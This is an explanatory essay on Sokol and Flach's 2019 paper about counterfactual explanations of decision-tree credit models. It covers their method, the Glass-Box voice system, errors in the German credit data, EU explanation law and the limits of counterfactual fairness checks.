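# Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach on counterfactual explanations and AI safety

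## The paper and the system it describes

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. When a lender's model rejects a loan application, for instance, the applicant might learn that having a skilled job instead of an unskilled one would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach (2019) asked how such explanations affect the safety of the system that gives them. They wrote that the format is popular because lay people can understand it and because it complies with the "right to explanation" that they find in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018.

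Both authors worked at the University of Bristol, where Flach has been Professor of Artificial Intelligence since 2003, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Peter Flach*. Sokol has since moved to the Università della Svizzera italiana in Switzerland. The People-Centered Computing Lab's *Kacper Sokol* describes him as a postdoctoral researcher who still works on explainability, now with a particular interest in medicine. Their paper appeared at SafeAI, a workshop held in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 as part of the AAAI conference, one of the main yearly meetings in artificial intelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-organised the workshop, and CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) gives the number of papers as 22. CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) lists separate sessions on automated driving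 and on attacks on machine-learning models, so a paper about credit scoring was somewhat unusual there.

Sokol and Flach start from the premise that transparency is a "necessary condition for creating a safe AI system", because it uncovers unintended or harmful behaviour. Counterfactual explanations provide transparency, but they also reveal how the model decides. This may let people copy the model or game it by changing their input to get a better decision without changing what the decision should measure. An attempt to make a system safer by making it transparent may therefore make it less safe. Sokol and Flach do not defend the premise that safety requires transparency, but little depends on it. Someone who thinks that an opaque system could be safe after enough testing can still ask whether explanations expose faults and whether they help attackers. The paper uses "safety" broadly, to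 cover errors in the model, unfair treatment of applicants, theft of a trade secret and leaks of personal data.

The explanations follow a fixed template. The first sentence begins "The prediction is" and gives the decision. The next begins "Had a small subset of features been different", names the changes, and ends with "the prediction would have been" the other decision "instead". A feature is one item of information about the case, such as the applicant's age or the size of the loan, and Sokol and Flach call the changed features the foil. The subset needs to be small because enough changes would describe a different applicant, and it would be unsurprising for the model to treat that person differently.

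### Finding counterfactuals in a decision tree

Both models in the paper are decision trees. A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. Each test, such as "loan amount at most 663", is called a split, and the number in it is the threshold. A learning program chooses the tests using past cases with known outcomes. It picks the test that best separates good payers from bad ones, then does the same within each of the two resulting groups. The finished tree may test one feature several times at different thresholds, and two branches may test entirely different features.

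In *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements*, a 2018 summary of their research, Sokol and Flach accept that decision trees explain themselves for small problems at most. Many people think trees never need further explanation, since anyone can read off the tests that led to a decision. But in a big tree those tests form a long list, and an applicant can't tell from it which conditions to blame, whereas a short counterfactual identifies them.

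The method for finding one comes from a two-page companion paper at the main AAAI conference, Sokol and Flach's *Desiderata for Interpretability* (2019), and a later journal article, Sokol and Flach's *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), fills in the arithmetic. The program works in four steps:

1. It collects every distinct test in the tree.
2. It describes each leaf by the answers on the path that leads there. A test is true, false, or not applicable if the path never reaches it.
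3. It compares the leaves in pairs and counts the tests on which they disagree. A test that applies to only one of the two leaves adds nothing to the count. The results fill a table with a row and a column for every leaf, the leaf-to-leaf distance matrix.
4. It finds the applicant's own leaf, looks along that row for leaves with a different decision, and takes the one with the smallest count. The tests on which the two leaves disagree become the foil.

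An invented tree with four leaves illustrates this. Neither the tree nor its applicants come from Sokol and Flach. The tree first checks the length of the loan. For loans of up to 24 months, it then checks the applicant's other loans, and for longer loans, it checks the applicant's time in their current job.

| Leaf | Loan runs at most 24 months | At most two other loans | At least four years in the job | Decision |
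|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | not applicable | accept |
| B | true | false | not applicable | refuse |
| C | false | not applicable | true | accept |
| D | false | not applicable | false | refuse |

Suppose an applicant wants a 36-month loan, has one other loan and has spent two years in the job. The case ends in leaf D, a refusal. Leaf C differs from D only in the time spent in the job, so the distance is 1. Leaf A differs from D in the length of the loan, and every other test applies to only one of the two leaves, so this distance is also 1. The program can therefore give two explanations of equal length. The model would have accepted the application if the applicant had been in the job for four years instead of two, or if the loan had run for 24 months instead of 36. Leaf A is in the other half of the tree, so a search that checked only the leaf next to D would have missed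 it.

The leaf-to-leaf distance is a lower bound on the number of answers that have to change, because it assumes the applicant passes every test that the original path never reached. If the applicant in the same example had five other loans instead of one, the case would still end in D, and the matrix would still show a distance of 1 between D and A. But a shorter loan would now lead to leaf B and another refusal. To reach A, the applicant would also have to pay off three of the other loans. A working program therefore has to check each candidate leaf against the applicant's full record, a step Sokol and Flach don't describe. The routine in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), a survey of such methods, avoids the problem by starting from the person's own data. For each leaf with the desired decision, it works out the smallest change to that data that would lead there.

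The count also does not reflect how far a value has to move, so one more month in a job and ten more years count the same if each changes the result of a single test. Sokol and Flach knew that their distance measure was a first attempt, and planned a version that would account for people's preferences and what an applicant can change.

Sokol and Flach write that because they can see inside the tree, their method "guarantees to produce all the possible counterfactuals" for a given person. Every conceivable applicant ends up in exactly one leaf, and the tree has a finite number of leaves, so any change that alters the decision must move the applicant to one of the leaves on the list. A program that could only send inputs to a hidden model and observe its outputs would seldom know whether it had found them all. Sokol and Flach chose trees so that they could study the explanations without worrying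 about whether a search had gone wrong.

In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) show that finding the closest counterfactual is easy for a single decision tree but NP-hard for common neural networks and for ensembles that pool many trees. No method can therefore be fast on every case unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. They also show that even a good approximation can be hard to compute. These are worst-case results, and results in practice look better. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) divided the input space of a forest of 100 shallow trees into regions once, in advance, and could then return the closest counterfactual for any applicant in under a second, though the number of regions can still grow exponentially as the trees get deeper. In *On Formal Counterfactual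 Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) computed counterfactuals with a formal guarantee for tree ensembles and neural networks, and found this efficient on a representative set of benchmarks.

### Two sets of credit data and a talking box

Sokol and Flach trained one tree on each of two public data sets. The older one, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 features and labels each of them a good or bad credit risk. The features include savings, the amount and purpose of the loan, the type of job, age, and a combined code for sex and marital status. Researchers have used these data for decades, often without knowing much about them. Ten months after the workshop, the UCI Machine Learning Repository published a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019). According to its documentation, the loans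 date from 1973 to 1975, 700 were good and 300 bad, and the sample contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had. The documentation also lists "severe errors" in the coding of the version Sokol and Flach used.

The other data set comes from FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores. In December 2017 FICO invited developers to build models on its data that were both accurate and explainable, as Quartz reported in *FICO is running a competition with Google*. The data cover 10,459 anonymised applications by homeowners for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, and *HELOC Applicant Risk Performance Evaluation by Topological Hierarchical Decomposition* (2018) counts 5,000 "Good" and 5,459 "Bad" cases among them. A case is bad if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind with a payment within 24 months. The 23 features, which OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023) lists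 by name, all summarise a credit history, such as the number of accounts with a balance or the months since the last late payment. They do not include sex, race or age, so any example of direct discrimination on these grounds had to come from the German data.

Sokol and Flach do not report the accuracy or size of their two trees, so readers cannot tell how much a strange explanation reflects the data and how much it reflects a badly fitted tree.

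They then annotated the features by hand, and much of what their system can do depends on these annotations. They described each feature in ordinary language where possible, and marked whether it is actionable, meaning that the person concerned can change it, as with the number of credit cards but not age. They also marked protected attributes such as gender or race. A user can then ask for the shortest explanation, one that uses or avoids a particular feature, or one that is actionable, and can also ask whether the decision is fair.

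Sokol and Flach named the system Glass-Box. They presented it in *Glass-Box* (2018) at IJCAI, another large conference on artificial intelligence. It was a device with a voice assistant, built from a Google hobby kit and running on the German data. Visitors could also type their questions into a chat window. Answering questions about a whole loan application out loud took too long, even with only 13 features, so Sokol and Flach printed cards for ten made-up applicants. A visitor scanned a card, took on that person's role, and could change details, such as the applicant's age, by talking to the device.

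Sokol and Flach's later article, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describes the conversation in detail. A plain "Why?" returns the shortest counterfactual. The user can exclude a feature from the counterfactual with "Why despite?" or require one with "Why given?" Repeating any of these questions produces longer and longer explanations until none are left. With "What if?" the user proposes a change and the system gives the resulting decision. When asked "Is the decision fair?", Glass-Box searches for a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute and reports unfair treatment if one exists.

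### What kind of evidence the paper offers

The evidence in the workshop paper consists of selected explanations from the two trees and lessons from showing the system to visitors at a local research festival, postgraduate students at Bristol, and researchers at IJCAI. Sokol and Flach had planned a user study for the conference, with a questionnaire to compare counterfactual explanations against the bare structure of the tree, but the workshop paper contains no results from it, and their companion paper leaves user studies to future work. The only figures come from the 2020 article, which mentions informal comments from 6 experts and 11 festival visitors. Many of these people were satisfied with the explanations. Their most common worry was that nobody could argue with the machine or persuade it that a decision was wrong. Since Sokol and Flach approached only people who had already shown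 an interest in the device, this satisfaction is probably weak evidence of how an actual loan applicant would react.

Sokol and Flach did not measure an attack either. Their next research problem is to find out how many explanations an adversary would need to steal or game a model. Each printed explanation comes straight from the tree, so it shows that this model treats this case in the way described. It cannot show how many applicants are in the same position, or whether another model trained on the same data would behave the same way.

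The authors group their material under four themes: explanation, debugging, fairness, and security and privacy. For explanation, they use the FICO tree to give two short answers to an applicant whom the model has rated "Bad". The debugging and fairness examples come from the German tree and concern savings, loan size and the applicant's sex. For security and privacy, the authors print a long explanation from the FICO tree with four conditions.

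## A refused applicant: which explanation to give

Sokol and Flach's first two explanations come from the FICO tree, and both concern an application rated "Bad". Sokol and Flach do not say whether the applicant is the same in both. In one, the rating would have been "Good" if the applicant had had at most 10 "satisfactory trades" instead of 20. A trade is a credit account, so, oddly, having fewer accounts in good order would have helped. In the other, the applicant had two trades that had ever been "up to 60 Days Overdue" and had a derogatory mark in the public record. With none, the rating would have been "Good".

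The explanation about overdue accounts gives the applicant something to check. The applicant learns that the file contains two such accounts and that, all else being equal, the model would have given the better rating without them. An applicant who has always paid on time can ask for the credit record and have the mistake corrected, while one who did pay late can tell a human reviewer if an illness or a lost job was the cause. But the applicant can't tell whether correcting only one of the two entries would be enough, and "up to 60 Days Overdue" could cover a payment that was one day late.

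Sokol and Flach think counterfactual explanations help a lender account for its decisions because the explanations are short, plain and open to follow-up questions. They also claim that counterfactuals comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), citing a 2018 law journal article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

### Whether a counterfactual satisfies the law

When Sokol and Flach wrote, the text of the GDPR left it unclear whether people had a right to have an automated decision explained. Its preamble mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but Article 15 grants only "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union removed much of this doubt by holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision mechanism works and of its result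 in their own case.

The dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment and found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, despite the refusal. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check what it had told her.

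The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in plain and concise language, so that the person can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could" be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

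That describes a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require companies to give one, nor did it say that one would be enough. People must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A single sentence about two overdue accounts would probably not meet this requirement, because the tree may have tested several other features on the way to the same leaf. Sokol and Flach's legal claim therefore holds in a weaker form, that a counterfactual can be part of a lawful explanation but is probably not sufficient on its own.

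The ruling also limits when a company can refuse to explain a decision because its scoring method is a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Austrian law excluded access as a general rule whenever a trade secret was at stake, which national law may not do.

The GDPR right concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if an employee has the final say. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness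 count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation.

It is less clear when applicants can start to use Article 86. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The provisions of the Act that it did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so the right may already formally be in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed too. A refused applicant may therefore have to wait until December 2027.

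### Reading too much into an explanation

Sokol and Flach warn that a counterfactual is local, so people must not extend it from one case to others. In the invented tree above, a shorter loan would have got one applicant accepted, but not an otherwise identical applicant with five other loans. Someone else with two overdue accounts might get a "Bad" rating even without those accounts. Sokol and Flach recommend giving some context with each explanation so that people know how far it applies. They also write that humans tend to generalise, and cite research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand things better than they do. This illusion is related to generalising from one applicant to another, but is a different mistake.

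Sokol later helped to test what people read into explanations. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a model that predicts a person's risk of chronic disease. About half of them had a decision tree, and the others had a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features. Everyone saw four types of explanation:

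- the model itself
- a chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a plot of how the prediction changes with two features
- a counterfactual

Participants then judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For example, one counterfactual was that a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 29, and a note described this as the smallest possible change. The lower body mass index alone would therefore not have been enough. But participants could not tell from this whether glucose and body mass index were the most influential of the seven features, so the right answer to that statement was "cannot infer".

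For counterfactuals, 53% of participants correctly judged the statement that could be settled from the explanation, and 39% recognised that the other could not be. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right a third of the time. The 39% was the highest of the four explanation types, so counterfactuals misled the fewest people. But participants understood the content of the plot (85%) and the importance chart (68%) much better. This counts against the view that lay people find counterfactuals easy to understand, although explanations that change only one feature, like those from the FICO tree, might be easier. Xuan and colleagues did not ask participants to apply an explanation to another person, so the study supports Sokol and Flach's warning only indirectly.

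### Why acting on an explanation can fail

Sokol and Flach also point out that counterfactuals "are not causal", but give no example. A counterfactual does not predict what will happen if the applicant tries to make the change, because changing one thing in real life often changes others.

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the model would have accepted them with two accounts in debt instead of five. The applicant pays off four of the accounts with a new loan, leaving two in debt, the remaining old account and the loan. But the model also checks for recent borrowing, and it refuses them again because of the new loan. The explanation was correct, since it described an applicant with fewer debts and no new loan. Even if the model had accepted the second application, the applicant would still owe the same amount and might be no better able to repay. Sokol and Flach describe this kind of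 risk in general terms, writing that misinterpreted counterfactuals could cause "indirect harm" to the people involved.

A similar problem can arise when an applicant merely corrects an error. The FICO features all summarise the same credit history, so removing two overdue accounts could also change the number of months since the last late payment. The original explanation assumes that this number stays the same. To find out how the correction affects the decision, the lender has to run the whole corrected record through the model.

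### Choosing among equally short explanations

There are usually several counterfactuals that change the same number of features, and Sokol and Flach leave open which of them to give and whether all are equally important. In the invented tree, the lender could tell the applicant either to stay in the job longer or to take a shorter loan. Two people with identical records could therefore receive different advice, both of it true. The choice also gives the lender some control over what applicants find out. To avoid complaints, a lender could mention the length of the loan and leave out an equally short explanation that names the applicant's sex. Giving every explanation would prevent this, but it would reveal more of the model and could overwhelm the applicant.

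One of Sokol's later proposals is to compare the routes that lead to the different counterfactuals. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, treat each route as a series of steps, where every step is a set of changes to the person's features. Adding all the steps to the person's current data gives the counterfactual. They call the collection of all possible routes the explanatory multiverse, and compare routes by three properties:

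- *Agency* is the number of choices that remain open at a given step.
- *Loss of opportunity* is the drop in the share of counterfactuals that a person can still reach after a step without having to go back.
- *Choice complexity* reflects how early a route commits the person to some counterfactuals and closes off others.

Sokol and Flach give the example of a person who can't yet get a loan. Taking a full-time job and going to university might each lead to one eventually, but it is hard to do both. If both routes also require paying off a credit card, it makes sense to do that first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are four ways to be accepted. Paying off the card keeps all four open, while taking the job rules out three of the four. By this standard, a longer route can be better than the shortest one if it keeps more options open.

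This is more useful to someone planning the next few years than to an applicant who wants to dispute two past entries and so has no route to plan. The method also does not solve the causal problem, since a step that looks possible in the data may have side effects in real life.

Sokol has also proposed choosing counterfactuals by how uncertain the model's predictions for them are. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as when some borrowers with the same record repay and others don't. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when the lender has records of very few similar borrowers.

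Sokol and colleagues measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by training several models on the same data and calculating entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even chance between two outcomes. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the models' individual entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric uncertainty.

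Suppose two models predict whether a borrower will repay. If both give a 50% chance of repayment, total and aleatoric uncertainty are 1 bit each, and epistemic uncertainty is 0. If one gives 100% and the other gives 0%, the average is still 50% and total uncertainty is still 1 bit. But neither prediction has any uncertainty on its own, so aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the whole bit is epistemic.

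A good counterfactual should have low epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. Low epistemic uncertainty suggests that real people resemble the counterfactual, which would rule out advice such as having ten years in a job for a 19-year-old. It also makes the explanation less likely to stop being true once the lender retrains the model on new data, which matters to someone who needs a year to act on it. Low aleatoric uncertainty means that most similar people have the desired outcome. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) introduced this use of the two kinds of uncertainty.

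Sokol and colleagues tried two versions on nine data sets, including FICO's, and compared them with four existing methods. The version that used only uncertainty found counterfactuals that the models classified more confidently. But it did poorly on closeness to the person's original data, on the number of features changed and on giving similar people similar explanations. Adding a measure of distance improved closeness and stability but reduced confidence somewhat. It did not reduce the number of changed features, which was about the same as for the other methods, so an applicant who needs a short explanation would gain little from it.

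The experiments used groups of 20 neural networks and no human participants. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that inherently transparent models, such as decision trees, lack dedicated methods for reliably estimating the two kinds of uncertainty, so the approach does not carry over directly to the 2019 decision trees. The program also can't work out what a person is able to change, so someone has to annotate the features by hand. Sokol and colleagues consider the search for a single "best" explanation undesirable and would rather offer several with known strengths and limitations.

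### How much one counterfactual explains

Even a good counterfactual may explain very little, which could make the effort of choosing one seem misplaced. It describes an applicant whom the model would have treated differently, but gives no reason why the difference should matter. The person with two overdue accounts does not learn why the threshold is there, how much weight the model gives to other features, or whether such accounts predict default. Participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues seem to have felt something similar, since they were less satisfied with the level of detail in counterfactuals than in any of the other three types of explanation.

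The best reply is that an applicant can challenge a decision without understanding the whole model. If the two overdue accounts belong to someone else, the applicant only needs to know that they affected the result. With a decision tree, the counterfactual is also more than a comparison between two arbitrary cases, because it identifies a test that the model contains. This reply works well for people whose records contain a mistake. It does not help much if the record is accurate and the applicant thinks the rule itself is unfair, because that person needs to know how the model uses the feature in general. Xuan and colleagues suggest combining counterfactuals with a chart of feature importance, which would also correct the false belief that the features in the counterfactual must be the most important. They have not tested the combination, but it would come closer than a counterfactual alone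 to meeting the Court of Justice's requirement that people understand which of their data a company used and how.

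## Savings, loan size and sex: finding faults and bias in a credit model

Counterfactual explanations can also help the people who build a model, because a strange explanation may point to a mistake. Sokol and Flach give two strange explanations from the German tree, one about savings and one about loan size, and another example in which the applicant's sex changes the outcome. Errors in the documentation of the German data change what the savings and sex examples mean.

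### Savings: a fault in the labels

In the savings example, the model rejected an applicant it would have accepted with more than £100 in savings, no savings account, or savings of unknown status. The applicant therefore seems to have had a savings account with less than £100. Sokol and Flach conclude that, under this model, it is better to have no savings account, or not to disclose one, than to have modest savings, which is probably not what a lender would want.

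However, the rule disappears once the savings codes have the right labels. The data record savings as a code from 1 to 5, and a separate table defines each code. Sokol and Flach's wording follows the table that came with their version of the data, *Description of the German credit dataset*. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* reproduces a German table for the same loans that assigns the codes differently. The comparison below assumes that Sokol and Flach's version kept the original numbering. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages in the German table.

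| Code | Label Sokol and Flach relied on | Label in the German table | Borrowers | Share with bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 100 marks | no account or unknown | 603 | 36% |
| 2 | 100 to under 500 marks | under 100 marks | 103 | 33% |
| 3 | 500 to under 1,000 marks | 100 to under 500 marks | 63 | 17% |
| 4 | 1,000 marks or more | 500 to under 1,000 marks | 48 | 13% |
| 5 | no account or unknown | 1,000 marks or more | 183 | 17% |

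The refused applicant has savings code 1, which means that the applicant had no savings account or that the bank didn't know of one. Sokol and Flach's table wrongly gives this code as less than 100 marks, which they print as pounds. Codes 2 to 5 all mean that the applicant had an account. The corrected explanation is that the model would have accepted the application if the applicant had had a savings account of any size. This is an ordinary lending rule and roughly fits the data, although borrowers with under 100 marks did hardly better than those with no known account.

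The data has errors beyond the savings codes. Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, report that 11 of the 20 features needed correction, following a 2019 report by the statistician Ulrike Grömping. Wrong labels do not affect a model's accuracy, since the learning program uses only the codes. But *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, points out that wrong labels can make explanations counterintuitive.

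The counterfactual still exposed a fault, but in the code table rather than the model. If a developer had trusted the labels and changed the model so that code 5, supposedly "no account or unknown", counted against an applicant, the new model would have penalised the people with the most savings. A strange explanation is therefore a reason to check the data before changing the model.

### Loan size: smaller and larger loans both pass

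In the other strange explanation, the model refused a request for £836, although it would have accepted a request for at most £663 or for between £883 and £1,285. If everything else about the applicant stays the same, the model decides as follows:

| Amount requested | Decision |
|---|---|
| up to 663 | accept |
| between 663 and 883 | refuse |
| between 883 and 1,285 | accept |
| above 1,285 | not stated |

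Sokol and Flach call this non-monotonicity. A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with all others fixed, can push the decision in only one direction. Let *f(a)* be 1 if the model accepts a loan of size *a* and 0 if it refuses. If larger loans are never easier to get, *f(a)* ≥ *f(b)* whenever *a* < *b*. Here *f*(663) = 1 and *f*(836) = 0, as expected, but *f*(1,000) = 1, which breaks the rule.

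Decision trees often behave like this because they can test the same feature several times and each leaf has its own prediction. If only three past borrowers reached the leaf for loans between 663 and 883, and two of them defaulted, the tree will refuse everyone who reaches it. Sokol and Flach used the software library scikit-learn, which by default keeps splitting the tree until each leaf contains only good or only bad loans, where possible. They do not report whether they limited the splitting.

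The pattern might also reflect something in the data. According to the University of Hamburg's table, 3 of the 18 loans of up to 500 marks were bad (17%), compared with 34 of 98 between 500 and 1,000 marks (35%) and 51 of 190 between 1,000 and 1,500 (27%). The refused range falls in the middle band, which has the highest rate of the three. But differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and they would not explain why the refusals start at 663 and stop at 883. The data also include only people who received a loan. If the bank checked applicants for larger loans more carefully, those loans could look safer than they would be for the general public.

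The coding errors don't affect this example, because the loan amount is a number and needs no code table. However, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, someone applied an unknown monotonic transformation to the original amounts. This preserves the alternation between accepted and refused ranges, but nobody can tell how much money 836 originally stood for.

Sokol and Flach note that someone training a model could easily overlook this fault. An applicant who hears about it has little reason to report it and may just ask for £900. Because counterfactuals are logical conditions, Sokol and Flach suggest using them to find unintended behaviour automatically. If a lender specifies that larger loans must never be easier to get, a program can flag every counterfactual in which a larger loan turns a refusal into an acceptance. Savings are harder to check because someone has to decide where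 "unknown" belongs in the order, and the check depends on how accurate the labels are.

### Satisfactory accounts: a fault printed as an ordinary explanation

One of the FICO explanations would fail such a check, although Sokol and Flach present it as an ordinary example. In it, the applicant's rating would change from "Bad" to "Good" if they had at most 10 satisfactory accounts instead of 20. FICO's data dictionary, part of which IBM reproduces in a tutorial for its AI Explainability 360 toolkit, defines satisfactory accounts as past credit agreements that the applicant paid on time. It also specifies that the risk of a "Bad" rating must fall as the number of these accounts rises, but the tree did the opposite for this applicant.

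IBM's tutorial includes a simple model of the same data that behaves as FICO intended. It uses the number of satisfactory accounts and FICO's "external risk estimate", a combined score for which higher is better. An applicant with at most 17 satisfactory accounts needs a score above 75 for a "Good" rating, while one with more than 17 needs a score above 72. Someone with a score of 74 would therefore get "Good" with 20 accounts and "Bad" with 10. With only these two rules, the model classifies 69.7% of new cases correctly. A more complex model in the same tutorial reaches 72.6% and also gives better ratings to applicants with more satisfactory accounts.

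The dictionary is not completely reliable either. IBM's copy also lists a larger number of accounts ever 60 or more days overdue as reducing the risk, which is surely a mistake. The direction given for satisfactory accounts does agree with common sense. The entry for overdue accounts also shows that Sokol and Flach's other FICO explanation is worded incorrectly. It refers to accounts "up to 60 Days Overdue", but the feature counts accounts at least 60 days overdue, so even a correct counterfactual can mislead if its annotation is wrong.

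A lender can also prevent such faults when it builds the model. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) wrote that FICO asked participants in its challenge to respect the required directions for several features. They wrote that standard methods such as decision trees could not do this, and built a model that adds up risk points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it adds 1 point for fewer than 12 satisfactory accounts and 2 more for fewer than 17. An applicant with 10 accounts gets 3 points, one with 15 gets 2, and one with 20 gets none. Because points cannot be negative, having more satisfactory accounts can never increase the risk. Chen and colleagues found that their model was as accurate as other common methods, even with these constraints.

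A model like this could not have led to the odd explanation about satisfactory accounts. But somebody has to specify the right direction for each feature in advance, and counterfactuals are most useful for finding rules that nobody thought to forbid. Even so, counterfactuals are not enough on their own. Sokol and Flach saw the FICO explanation and did not comment on its direction.

### Sex and marital status

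In the fairness example, the program searches for changes to protected attributes, so nobody has to find the explanation strange. The outcome would have changed if the applicant had been "a male (single, married, separated, divorced or widowed)" instead of "a female (married, separated or divorced)". Sokol and Flach present this as disparate treatment, a different decision caused by a protected attribute. They do not say whether the model accepted or refused the woman.

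Because the German data combine sex and marital status in a single code, a program cannot change one without choosing a value for the other. The labels are also wrong. If the numbering stayed the same here too, the codes compare as follows:

| Code | Label Sokol and Flach relied on | Label in the German table | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | divorced or separated man | divorced or separated man | 50 |
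| 2 | divorced, separated or married woman | divorced, separated or married woman, or single man | 310 |
| 3 | single man | married or widowed man | 548 |
| 4 | married or widowed man | single woman | 92 |

Sokol and Flach's table also has a fifth code, for single women, which the German table lacks. The applicant in their example has code 2, which covers two groups, and the German table gives a separate percentage for each. If these percentages are right, 204 of the 310 borrowers with this code were single men and 106 were women. The "female" applicant was therefore more likely to be a man than a woman, unless other details of the application suggest otherwise. The "male" alternatives include single women.

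A weaker version of the example still shows that the model treats people differently by sex. Changing only the applicant's sex changes the decision in all three cases. If the applicant was a married woman, an otherwise identical man would have code 3. If she was divorced or separated, he would have code 1. If the applicant was a single man, an otherwise identical woman would have code 4. The explanation may still have the applicant's sex wrong, and the direction of the bias depends on marital status.

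A lender can't fix this by relabelling the data, because the records don't show which borrowers in code 2 are men. R Documentation's *Credit Default Data*, which describes the same loans, also puts divorced women and single men in one category. Researchers have still continued to extract sex from this feature. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists German Credit among the three most popular data sets in fairness research and advises treating experiments that use sex from it as "noisy at best". Four years later, *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still used the old labels to sort the borrowers into men and women.

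### What a fairness check can and cannot establish

If the labels are correct, one counterfactual that changes only a protected attribute is enough to prove disparate treatment in that case. The lender cannot reply that women in the data had lower incomes or shorter employment, because the two applications are otherwise identical. A critic can also show that the model uses the attribute without knowing how often such cases occur.

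Finding no such counterfactual for one applicant does not show that the model treats everyone else fairly, because a decision tree may test sex on one branch and not on another. A lender with access to the tree can check whether any split uses sex, but even a tree without such a split may use proxies, features that carry much of the same information. The FICO data leave out sex and race, so a search for counterfactuals about either would find none, whatever the model does.

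Szepannek and Lübke illustrate the problem with a simulation based on the corrected German data. They replaced the combined feature for sex and marital status with an invented gender feature based on the borrower's checking account. In their training data, they labelled the 319 borrowers with a positive or zero balance as women, and the 381 with an overdrawn account or no account as men. Their figures imply that about 12% of these "women" and 43% of the "men" had bad loans. They trained a model that used the checking account but not gender. Changing someone's gender in the records could not affect the model's decision, so a counterfactual check on gender would reveal no bias, even though the model would heavily favour women.

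Szepannek and Lübke measure such differences by comparing the shares of men and women that the model accepts and refuses. For each decision, they multiply the difference between the two shares by the logarithm of their ratio, and they add the two results to get an index. If a lender accepts 80% of women and 50% of men, for example, the index is 0.3 × ln(0.8/0.5) + (−0.3) × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.42. It is 0 when the shares are equal. They adapted the index from a measure of how much a population has changed, on which a value above 0.25 conventionally indicates an unstable population.

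A high value doesn't prove that a model is unfair, because the groups may differ in how often they repay, as they do in this simulation. Definitions of fairness can also conflict. If two groups have different default rates, a model whose predicted risks are accurate for both generally can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates in each group. Sokol and Flach write that counterfactuals can reveal disparate treatment and also disparate impact, meaning worse results for a group as a whole. A single counterfactual can't reveal disparate impact, because it doesn't show how many people in each group the model accepts.

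A researcher can ask what the decision would have been if the person's sex and everything it influences had been different, rather than change only the entry for sex. In the simulation, this includes the checking account. Szepannek and Lübke estimate how much of each feature gender explains, subtract that part, and train the model on what remains. They found that this could remove unfairness without much loss of accuracy unless the features depended too strongly on gender. But this approach requires a causal model of how sex affects a person's finances, and researchers may disagree about that model.

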